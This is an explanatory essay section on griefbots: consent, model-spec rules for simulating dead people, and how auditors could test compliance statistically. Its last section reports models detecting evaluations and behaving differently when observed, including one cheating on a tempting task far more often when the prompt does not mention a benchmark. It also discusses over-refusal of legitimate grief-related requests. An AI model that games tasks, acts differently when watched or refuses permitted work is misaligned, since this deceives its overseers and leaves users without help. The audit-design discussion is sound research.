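People made memorial pages online long before social networks offered them. *Generative Ghosts* describes how people in the early days of the web routinely devoted part of their personal home pages to a dead parent or pet, and how the Virtual Memorial Garden began collecting short obituaries in 1996. Mourners later used Facebook profiles in the same way. After the shooting at Virginia Tech in 2007, users persuaded Facebook to keep victims' profiles online. In 2009 a new feature suggested that people get back in touch with friends, some of whom had died. Facebook responded by publicising its memorialised accounts, which it left out of such suggestions.

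Here the custom came first, and the company adapted to it after upsetting people. Morse (2024), drawing on a national survey of Israeli internet users, describes a similar pattern in which products built for communicating with the dead had failed, while people adapted ordinary online services instead. Most people in the Fudan study likewise turned to general chatbots. So the growing use of griefbots isn't simply something companies have imposed.

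A company can still make simulations of dead friends seem publicly accepted by switching them on by default, sending users notifications until they reply, and citing the number of conversations as proof of approval. *Artificially Alive*, as published by AlphaGalileo, describes a related idea, "spectral labor", from the researchers Divon and Pentzold, who argue that AI systems put the dead to work without their consent. Usage figures are decent evidence of acceptance only if people looked for the feature themselves and could easily stop using it. Even then, the figures exclude relatives who wanted nothing to do with it.

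Accepting memorial pages doesn't mean accepting griefbots, which add new statements in the dead person's name. Most of Choice Mutual's respondents wanted memorial pages but found grief technology creepy.

Fixed rules carry the opposite risk, that they become outdated as customs change. The Catholic Church forbade cremation until 1963, so a developer writing rules for a Catholic country in 1950 might have treated a request to plan a cremation as disrespectful. In 2026, 48 percent of Choice Mutual's respondents wanted to be cremated. Taste can also become stricter. Victorian families commonly posed for photographs with dead children, which many of their descendants find disturbing. Developers should therefore keep the reason for a rule but review its details every few years. People will probably still want their secrets kept in 2060, but they may disagree with today's rules about how soon after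 a funeral a company may send an email.

### Duties and defaults

Four duties have support across several of these traditions and should not depend on a user's settings:

- Obey a person's recorded refusal to be simulated.
- Never present invented words or acts of a dead person as real.
- Keep private what the dead person, or people who wrote to her, said in confidence.
- Do not use a simulation of the dead to sell things to mourners.

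Other rules should be defaults, which the people named here may change:

- A close relative may simulate someone who left no instructions, but only for private use. The family may agree to a wider audience.
- A griefbot does not contact anyone first. Each user may turn on messages, such as a reminder of a birthday.
- The model avoids a dead person's name or image where the family has publicly asked for this. The family may end the restriction.
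- The model does not volunteer criticism of someone who has just died. Any user may ask for it.
- The closest relative speaks for the dead person. She may have chosen somebody else while alive, and others may challenge a decision that affects them.

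## Writing rules for a model and auditing whether it keeps them

A developer who accepted these duties and defaults would still have to word them so that a model can follow them and others can check the result. Developers write such rules in a model specification, a document that states how a model should behave. An audit is a structured check of whether the model and its developer keep those rules.

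### What developers have written

OpenAI published the latest version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values. One is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That should rule out joking with a widow the day after the funeral, but it doesn't settle whose norms are relevant when her family disagrees.

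Some earlier changes apply more directly to griefbots. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a section added to the Spec in October 2025 that discourages language likely to isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model. A simulated mother who urged her daughter to stay in and talk would breach it. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, such as the words "brother killer" in the request about Diogo Jota. The notes describe four rounds of changes to the Spec between September 2025 and August 2026, and none of the descriptions mentions dead people.

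The Spec covers the model's behavior, while OpenAI's usage policies bind the people and companies that use it. The policies of October 2025 forbade using someone's likeness, including their voice, without their consent in ways that could confuse people about what was authentic. OpenAI replaced them with its *Usage policies* (2026) on 20 November 2026. A ban worded like the 2025 one suits the living better than the dead, because it leaves open whether heirs can consent for someone who never did. It would also probably permit a griefbot that is labelled as one, even if nobody had agreed to it. OpenAI has been stricter in the past. Spitale and Germani report that after press coverage of Joshua Barbeau's conversations with his simulated fiancée, the company temporarily cut Project December off from its GPT-3 model, citing concerns about bots that mimic real people without explicit consent.

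The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude mostly explains values and relies on the model's judgement. Its most relevant guidance is its honesty rules, which apply to sincere assertions. Lines spoken in a role-play that the user set up therefore don't count as lies, but Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. This distinction is harder to apply to griefbots. The woman in the Fudan study who didn't remember any windy day with a scarf had set up the role-play herself, yet she sincerely wanted to know whether the story was true. A daughter who asks her simulated father "Is it really you?" may not know how sincerely she means it.

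Character.AI removed the chatbot of Jennifer Crecente under its ban on impersonation. Read literally, that ban would also cover a chatbot that a daughter makes of her own mother and shows to nobody. ElevenLabs forbids cloning a voice without consent or a legal right. As of 2025, its most accurate cloning option made the speaker read a short text aloud so that software could compare the voices. A son therefore couldn't use it to clone his dead mother's voice from her voicemails. The quicker option, which needs far less audio, asked the user only to tick a box confirming that they had the necessary rights, so anyone with the voicemails could use it, whether or not they had those rights.

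A published rule is also weak evidence of what a model does. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a target for its models, not a description of their present behaviour. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and adds that only using the models can show how closely they follow it.

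### Eight safeguards and the evidence for each

Spitale and Germani offer the fullest list of safeguards for griefbots. An outsider can check the safeguards on what the system writes by talking to it. Others cover what the company does before the first conversation or after the last one, and an auditor needs the company's records to check those.

| Safeguard | What an outsider can test | What needs company records |
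|---|---|---|
| The person chose to have a griefbot while alive | Nothing | A dated instruction from that person |
| The data donor and the user both agreed | Whether the service asks new users | Proof of the donor's consent |
| The company uses only data provided for the purpose | Little, unless a reply repeats something private | A list of every file and its source |
| The system makes clear that it is artificial | Labels and replies | Any setting that turns the labels off |
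| It serves remembrance or grief support only | Whether it advertises or campaigns | Contracts with advertisers |
| Access is limited | Whether a stranger can open it | Access logs |
| Heirs can revise, pause or retire it | Whether the service offers a way to ask | Past requests and how long each took |
| It has minimal agency and makes up no new memories | Invented events, and messages it sends first | A log of all messages the service started |

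These safeguards are stricter than the defaults suggested earlier, mainly because they require the person's own consent. The last safeguard is hard to meet with current technology, because Spitale and Germani want a griefbot to preserve and not to reinvent, while a language model composes every sentence afresh. They would also exclude the Pelkey video. They argue that dying might have changed how Pelkey saw the world, and that no archive could contain that experience. This is true of every dead person's archive, but it matters much more when the simulation is addressing a judge than when it is talking to the person's daughter.

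To check consent, an auditor could draw 50 griefbots at random from the company's list and ask for the consent document for each. The company should not choose the sample. The auditor would check whether the donor signed the document before dying, whether it covers a griefbot or only the storage of messages, and who the company believes uploaded the data.

Auditors can test a company's checks for proof of authority by trying to get past them. In 2025 the American organisation Consumer Reports tried to clone voices from publicly available recordings, using products from six companies. Four of the companies, including ElevenLabs, had no technical means of confirming that the speaker had agreed. In a similar test for griefbots, a volunteer would pose as the executor of an invented dead woman and see what proof the company asks for. The volunteer should submit obviously inadequate documents rather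 than forged ones, since forging a court's appointment of an executor is a crime in most places.

Deletion is the hardest of these rules to verify. An auditor can set up a griefbot from a volunteer's messages, include a sentence that appears nowhere else, ask the company to delete everything, and then try to get the chatbot to repeat the sentence. If it does, the company has failed. If it doesn't, the auditor has learned little, because the messages may still be on a server that the chatbot no longer uses.

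*Security technical requirements for virtual digital human*, a draft local standard from Beijing's market regulator (北京市市场监督管理局), would require better evidence. It covers digital humans in general. When a service ends, the provider would have to irreversibly delete the training, annotation and configuration data, record who deleted it, when and how, and use specialised tools to confirm that nobody can recover it. The draft would also require a hidden label in the output that survives compression and cropping, which would help a family trace a copied video to its maker.

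The draft does not mention the dead, and its rules would need changes to suit them. The user gives consent to collect a face or voice, but a griefbot's user is seldom the person it imitates. The list of things to delete omits the trained model, although a fine-tuned griefbot keeps much of its donor's style in its parameters. The provider should also have to return the family's originals before deleting anything.

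Records should also cover a service's retirement, because it may stop answering but keep sending reminders or charging a subscription. A recent audit of popular online platforms, cited by Manning and colleagues, gives little reason for optimism, since most of them still offered no meaningful support after a user's death.

### From a duty to a rule

No one can audit a duty to "treat the dead with respect", because two people can read the same reply and disagree about whether it complies. A checkable rule states when it applies, what behaviour it requires, what the exceptions are, and who may change it.

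The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives each instruction a level of authority, a scheme that rules about simulating the dead could use. Nobody can override a root-level rule in a conversation, and only OpenAI can change a system-level one. Below these are defaults that app developers may change, defaults that users may change as well, and guidelines that even an implicit request can override. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. A rule against inventing memories should therefore not be a guideline, since a user who asked for a realistic simulation of their dead father would lift it without meaning to.

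The two rules below are illustrations. No developer has adopted them.

| | Playing a user's dead parent | Mocking a dead private person |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An adult asks the model, in a private conversation, to speak as their own dead parent | Someone asks for a joke or insult about an identifiable person who has died and who held no public role |
| Required behaviour | Play the part. Take every claim about the parent's life, opinions or wishes from what the user supplied. If nothing supplied answers a question, leave the role for a sentence and say so. Stop when asked, without pleading | Decline jokes about the death, the manner of death or the relatives' grief, and accusations without a source. Offer to help with something else |
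| Exceptions | Decline if the parent refused to be simulated. Leave the role if the user seems to believe the parent is really present. Openly fictional scenes may invent | Affectionate tributes; accurate accounts of wrongdoing; abuse quoted in order to report or study it; people writing about someone who harmed them |
| Who may change it | Users choose the tone and whether the model uses "I" or "she". An app's developer may add limits. Nobody may lift the ban on invented facts or override a refusal | Users may explain why an exception applies. An app's developer may make the rule stricter. For public replies nobody may loosen it |

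A specification usually adds examples to rules like these. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples in the October version have obvious answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. An example in which the model refuses to call a murdered child stupid would have the same fault.

A more useful example is a daughter who types, "Tell me you forgive me," to a model playing her dead father. The model has no evidence about forgiveness, so a strict reading of the parent rule would make it leave the role. But the model may say the words, because she asked for them and knows that she chose them. If she asks, "Did you ever forgive me?", she is asking about her father, and the model should leave the role. The two requests are worded similarly and some users will confuse them, but the distinction preserves much of the comfort that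 people in the Fudan study described.

Suppose a man asks a model simulating his dead mother to approve a sale of her house that his sister opposes. Even if he dictates the words, he may well show them to his sister, so the model should decline to give the mother's approval and offer to help him explain his own reasons.

The mockery rule can be hard to apply. For example, a woman might ask for a savage limerick about her dead stepfather, who beat her but held no public role and was never convicted. The model should write it, because her accusation is first-hand and the poem is about her own life. If she asks a chatbot on a social network to post it under a memorial message from his sister, the stricter standard for public replies applies, though she can still post it herself.

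"Private person" also needs a definition. A reasonable one is someone who neither held public office nor sought public attention. This includes most people who became known only through the way they died, such as disaster victims. It excludes footballers such as Jota, so a developer needs a further rule for them that allows jokes about missed penalties but not about a fatal crash.

### Tests that already exist

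Several existing tests cover part of what an audit would need. In June 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, released RealityTest, which measures whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked. It uses the ways real users try to find out, in five languages and in both text and speech. An auditor could adapt it to griefbots by having users hold a long, affectionate conversation with a simulated parent and then ask what it is.

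XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests for over-refusal, which is when a model refuses a legitimate request. It has 250 harmless prompts, many of which resemble dangerous ones ("How do I kill a Python process?"), and 200 that a model should refuse. Auditors can copy this design for rules about the dead, because a legitimate question about how someone died can resemble a ghoulish one.

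Benchmarks for role-play mostly measure how good the imitation is. *Character-LLM* (Shao et al., 2023) trained models to play figures such as Beethoven, Cleopatra and Julius Caesar, then interviewed them and had another model grade the answers. The training included scenes that discouraged the models from showing knowledge their characters could not have had, so that a model playing Beethoven would respond with confusion when asked for computer code. This is useful for griefbots, because a simulated grandmother who answers questions about events after her death is making something up. But the grading doesn't cover consent. Family permission was not an issue for figures like Cleopatra, and a model could get a perfect score while simulating someone who had refused to be simulated.

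OpenAI uses its own prompts to test whether its models follow the Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, reports significant improvement since the previous May but still "significant room for growth". OpenAI promises to add test cases found in real use, and outsiders could ask it to include cases about deceased people.

### An audit of 300 requests

To test a chatbot against rules like these, an auditor might write 150 requests it should decline and 150 it should answer. The first set would include requests for insults about a neighbour's fatal accident, requests to present an invented quotation as a dead man's own words, and requests to play a dead mother who had written that she never wanted to be simulated. The second would include requests for funny eulogies, questions about a dead politician's crimes, requests to explain coroners' reports, and ordinary requests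 to play a dead parent.

It helps to write the requests in pairs that differ in one important fact, such as "Write a roast of my neighbour, who died in a crash" and "Write a funny eulogy for my neighbour, who died in a crash and asked for no long faces". A filter that reacts to the words "died in a crash" will treat both requests alike and get one wrong. The auditor should also write down in advance what a correct reply must contain, since declining can mean refusing outright or, under the parent rule, stepping out of the role for a sentence.

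Two raters then read all the replies without seeing each other's marks. Suppose that for the 150 requests the model should decline, they mark the replies like this:

| | Second rater: violation | Second rater: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: violation | 4 | 3 |
| First rater: no violation | 2 | 141 |

They agree on 145 of the 150 replies, or 96.7 percent. That sounds excellent, but violations are so rare that two raters who marked replies almost at random, at the same rates, would also agree most of the time. The first rater finds a violation in 7 replies and the second in 6, so the agreement expected by chance is

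(7/150 × 6/150) + (143/150 × 144/150) ≈ 0.917.

A common measure called Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement and divides by the most that could remain:

κ = (0.967 − 0.917) / (1 − 0.917) ≈ 0.60.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A value of 0.60 is usable but not impressive, so the auditor should look at the five disputed replies before trusting the total. If a third rater settles them and finds two more violations, the model has failed 6 times in 150, or 4 percent.

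The true failure rate could be noticeably lower or higher, because another 150 requests of the same kind would give a somewhat different count. For a failure rate *p* in *n* requests, one standard formula for a 95 percent interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

With *p* = 0.04 and *n* = 150, the interval runs from about 1.8 to 8.5 percent. A company that reported only "4 percent" would leave out that its model's failure rate could be as high as one in twelve.

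An audit can also find no failures even if the model sometimes fails. If the true failure rate is 2 percent, the chance of 150 clean replies in a row is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5 percent. So after 150 clean replies, an auditor still can't confidently rule out a rate near 2 percent, which would mean 20,000 bad replies for a chatbot that receives a million such requests. To lower that limit to half a percent, the auditor would need about 600 clean replies.

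The other 150 requests measure how often the model declines when it should help. Suppose it wrongly declines 18 of them, and a second model refuses most requests that mention a death.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Violations among 150 requests it should decline | 6 (4%, interval 1.8% to 8.5%) | 0 (true rate could still be near 2%) |
| Refusals among 150 requests it should answer | 18 (12%, interval 7.7% to 18.2%) | 105 (70%, interval 62.2% to 76.8%) |

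Publishing only the first row would make the second model look better, even though it refuses most people who want help with a eulogy. A company should report both rates rather than average them, because the two kinds of error harm different people. A developer can reasonably accept more over-refusal from a rule against inventing a dead person's confession than from one about jokes.

These intervals assume that the 150 requests are independent of one another, and auditors often break this assumption to save effort. If they write 30 situations and word each in five ways, replies within a situation will tend to succeed or fail together. For groups of *m* requests with correlation ρ, the effective number is

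*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.5, the 150 requests give only as much information as 50 independent ones, so finding no violations is still consistent with a true violation rate of almost 6 percent. The requests should also resemble what people really ask, because no formula can correct for kinds of request the auditor never thought to include, such as questions about a coroner's report.

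### Long conversations, other languages and recent deaths

An audit of single replies can miss most of what happens when someone uses a griefbot for months. Small risks add up over that time. If each reply has a 0.5 percent chance of containing an invented memory, and the chances are independent, a conversation of 100 replies has a 39 percent chance of containing at least one. The chances are probably not independent, because once a model has invented a memory, such as a camping trip, it stays in the conversation and later replies can build on it.

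A model can also lose instructions during a long conversation. OpenAI's October 2025 Spec explains that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software cuts it, giving priority to keeping the newest and most relevant parts, and that the user may not know this. A daughter might tell a simulation of her mother on the first evening that her mother hated being called "Mummy" and that the simulation must never give an opinion on the divorce. Three weeks later, the model may no longer have that message. A developer can store such instructions separately and include them each time the model replies. To test whether the model still follows the instruction about the divorce, an auditor would state it once, continue the conversation for 200 messages, and ask about the divorce at several points.

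Each additional language needs its own requests, written by people who speak it, because translation can make an insult milder or harsher. Japanese speakers usually leave out the subject of a sentence, so a rule triggered by the word "I" would miss many first-person simulations. Splitting the audit among five languages leaves only 30 requests of each kind per language, and a model that fails nearly 10 percent of the time could still pass all 30. An auditor with a fixed budget should therefore test two or three languages thoroughly and name the ones left out.

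A model also has no information about deaths after its training data ends unless it can search for them. A model whose data ended in the spring of 2026 would not know about Dolly Parton's death that August, and might correct a fan who mentioned it. Search solves this for famous people but seldom for private individuals, such as a user's chemistry teacher. Rules should therefore depend on what the user reports as well as on what the model can confirm. If a user writes that her mother died on Tuesday, the model should treat her word as enough reason to respond kindly.

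A model should be less trusting of a claim that someone has died when believing it would lead the model to allow something it would otherwise refuse. For example, a man might falsely say that his former girlfriend has died to get a model to speak in her voice. Developers can remove the incentive for such lies by protecting dead people at least as strongly as living ones. Sora's exemption for "historical figures" gave dead people weaker protection. The audit should include true reports of recent deaths, false reports that living people have died, and cases where the user doesn't mention that the person has died.

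### Raters who disagree about respect

Raters sometimes disagree because the question is vague. When asked "Is this reply respectful?", each rater may apply the customs of their own family. Almost anyone can answer "Does the reply describe an event that the user did not mention?" by reading the conversation. Most of the parent rule can be broken down into specific questions like this one, so an auditor who finds a low kappa should first try rewriting the question.

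Better wording won't remove all disagreement about whether a reply follows a rule. Two careful people may disagree about whether a eulogy that mentions a man's drinking is affectionate. Suppose eight out of ten raters accept a reply that names a recently dead Aboriginal man, and the two who object are the only Aboriginal raters. The reply would pass under a majority vote. The audit report should instead give the results for each group, and when a rule exists to protect a particular community, that community's judgement should count for more.

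Recruiting enough people for this is feasible, since OpenAI ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. An audit of griefbots should include recently bereaved raters, who may notice a cruel phrase that others miss. Auditors should let these raters skip any conversation and shouldn't ask them to read hundreds.

### Models that recognise a test

An audit is informative only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is checking. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it detects a test, but recent models often detect tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases in the institute's testing. The institute also finds that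 several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

A model's ability to detect a test undermines an audit only if it changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during its own behavioural audits. In 43 percent of the transcripts, it found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little indication of the effect's size or direction.

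A small experiment on a related model suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of attempts at a task designed to tempt it, but in 7 percent when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The author calls the work very tentative, and cheating on a task differs greatly from mocking the dead. But a model that cheats less when a prompt mentions a benchmark might also invent fewer memories when a conversation looks like an audit.

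Requests written for an audit are easy to recognise because they have tidy grammar, an invented name and exactly the facts that the rule requires. Real mourners may write late at night, misspell words and mention things that have no bearing on the rule. Auditors can make their tests more realistic by asking bereaved volunteers to donate conversations, changing the names and removing other people's messages, and then replaying each conversation to the model up to the point where the rule applies.

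Auditors can also copy peralice's method and run all 300 requests twice, once as written and once with a line announcing a test. If the line reduces violations from 6 to 1, the model's good behaviour depends partly on being watched. If the number doesn't change, the model may behave consistently, or it may have recognised the test both times.

Checking real conversations would avoid this problem, but conversations with a simulated parent are among the most private, and an auditor who read them would break the confidences the rules are meant to protect. A company could instead run grading software on its own servers and release only the number of violations it finds. Outsiders would then need to check the software. They could have volunteers hold ordinary-looking conversations through ordinary accounts, mark the violations themselves, and ask the company how many its software had caught.
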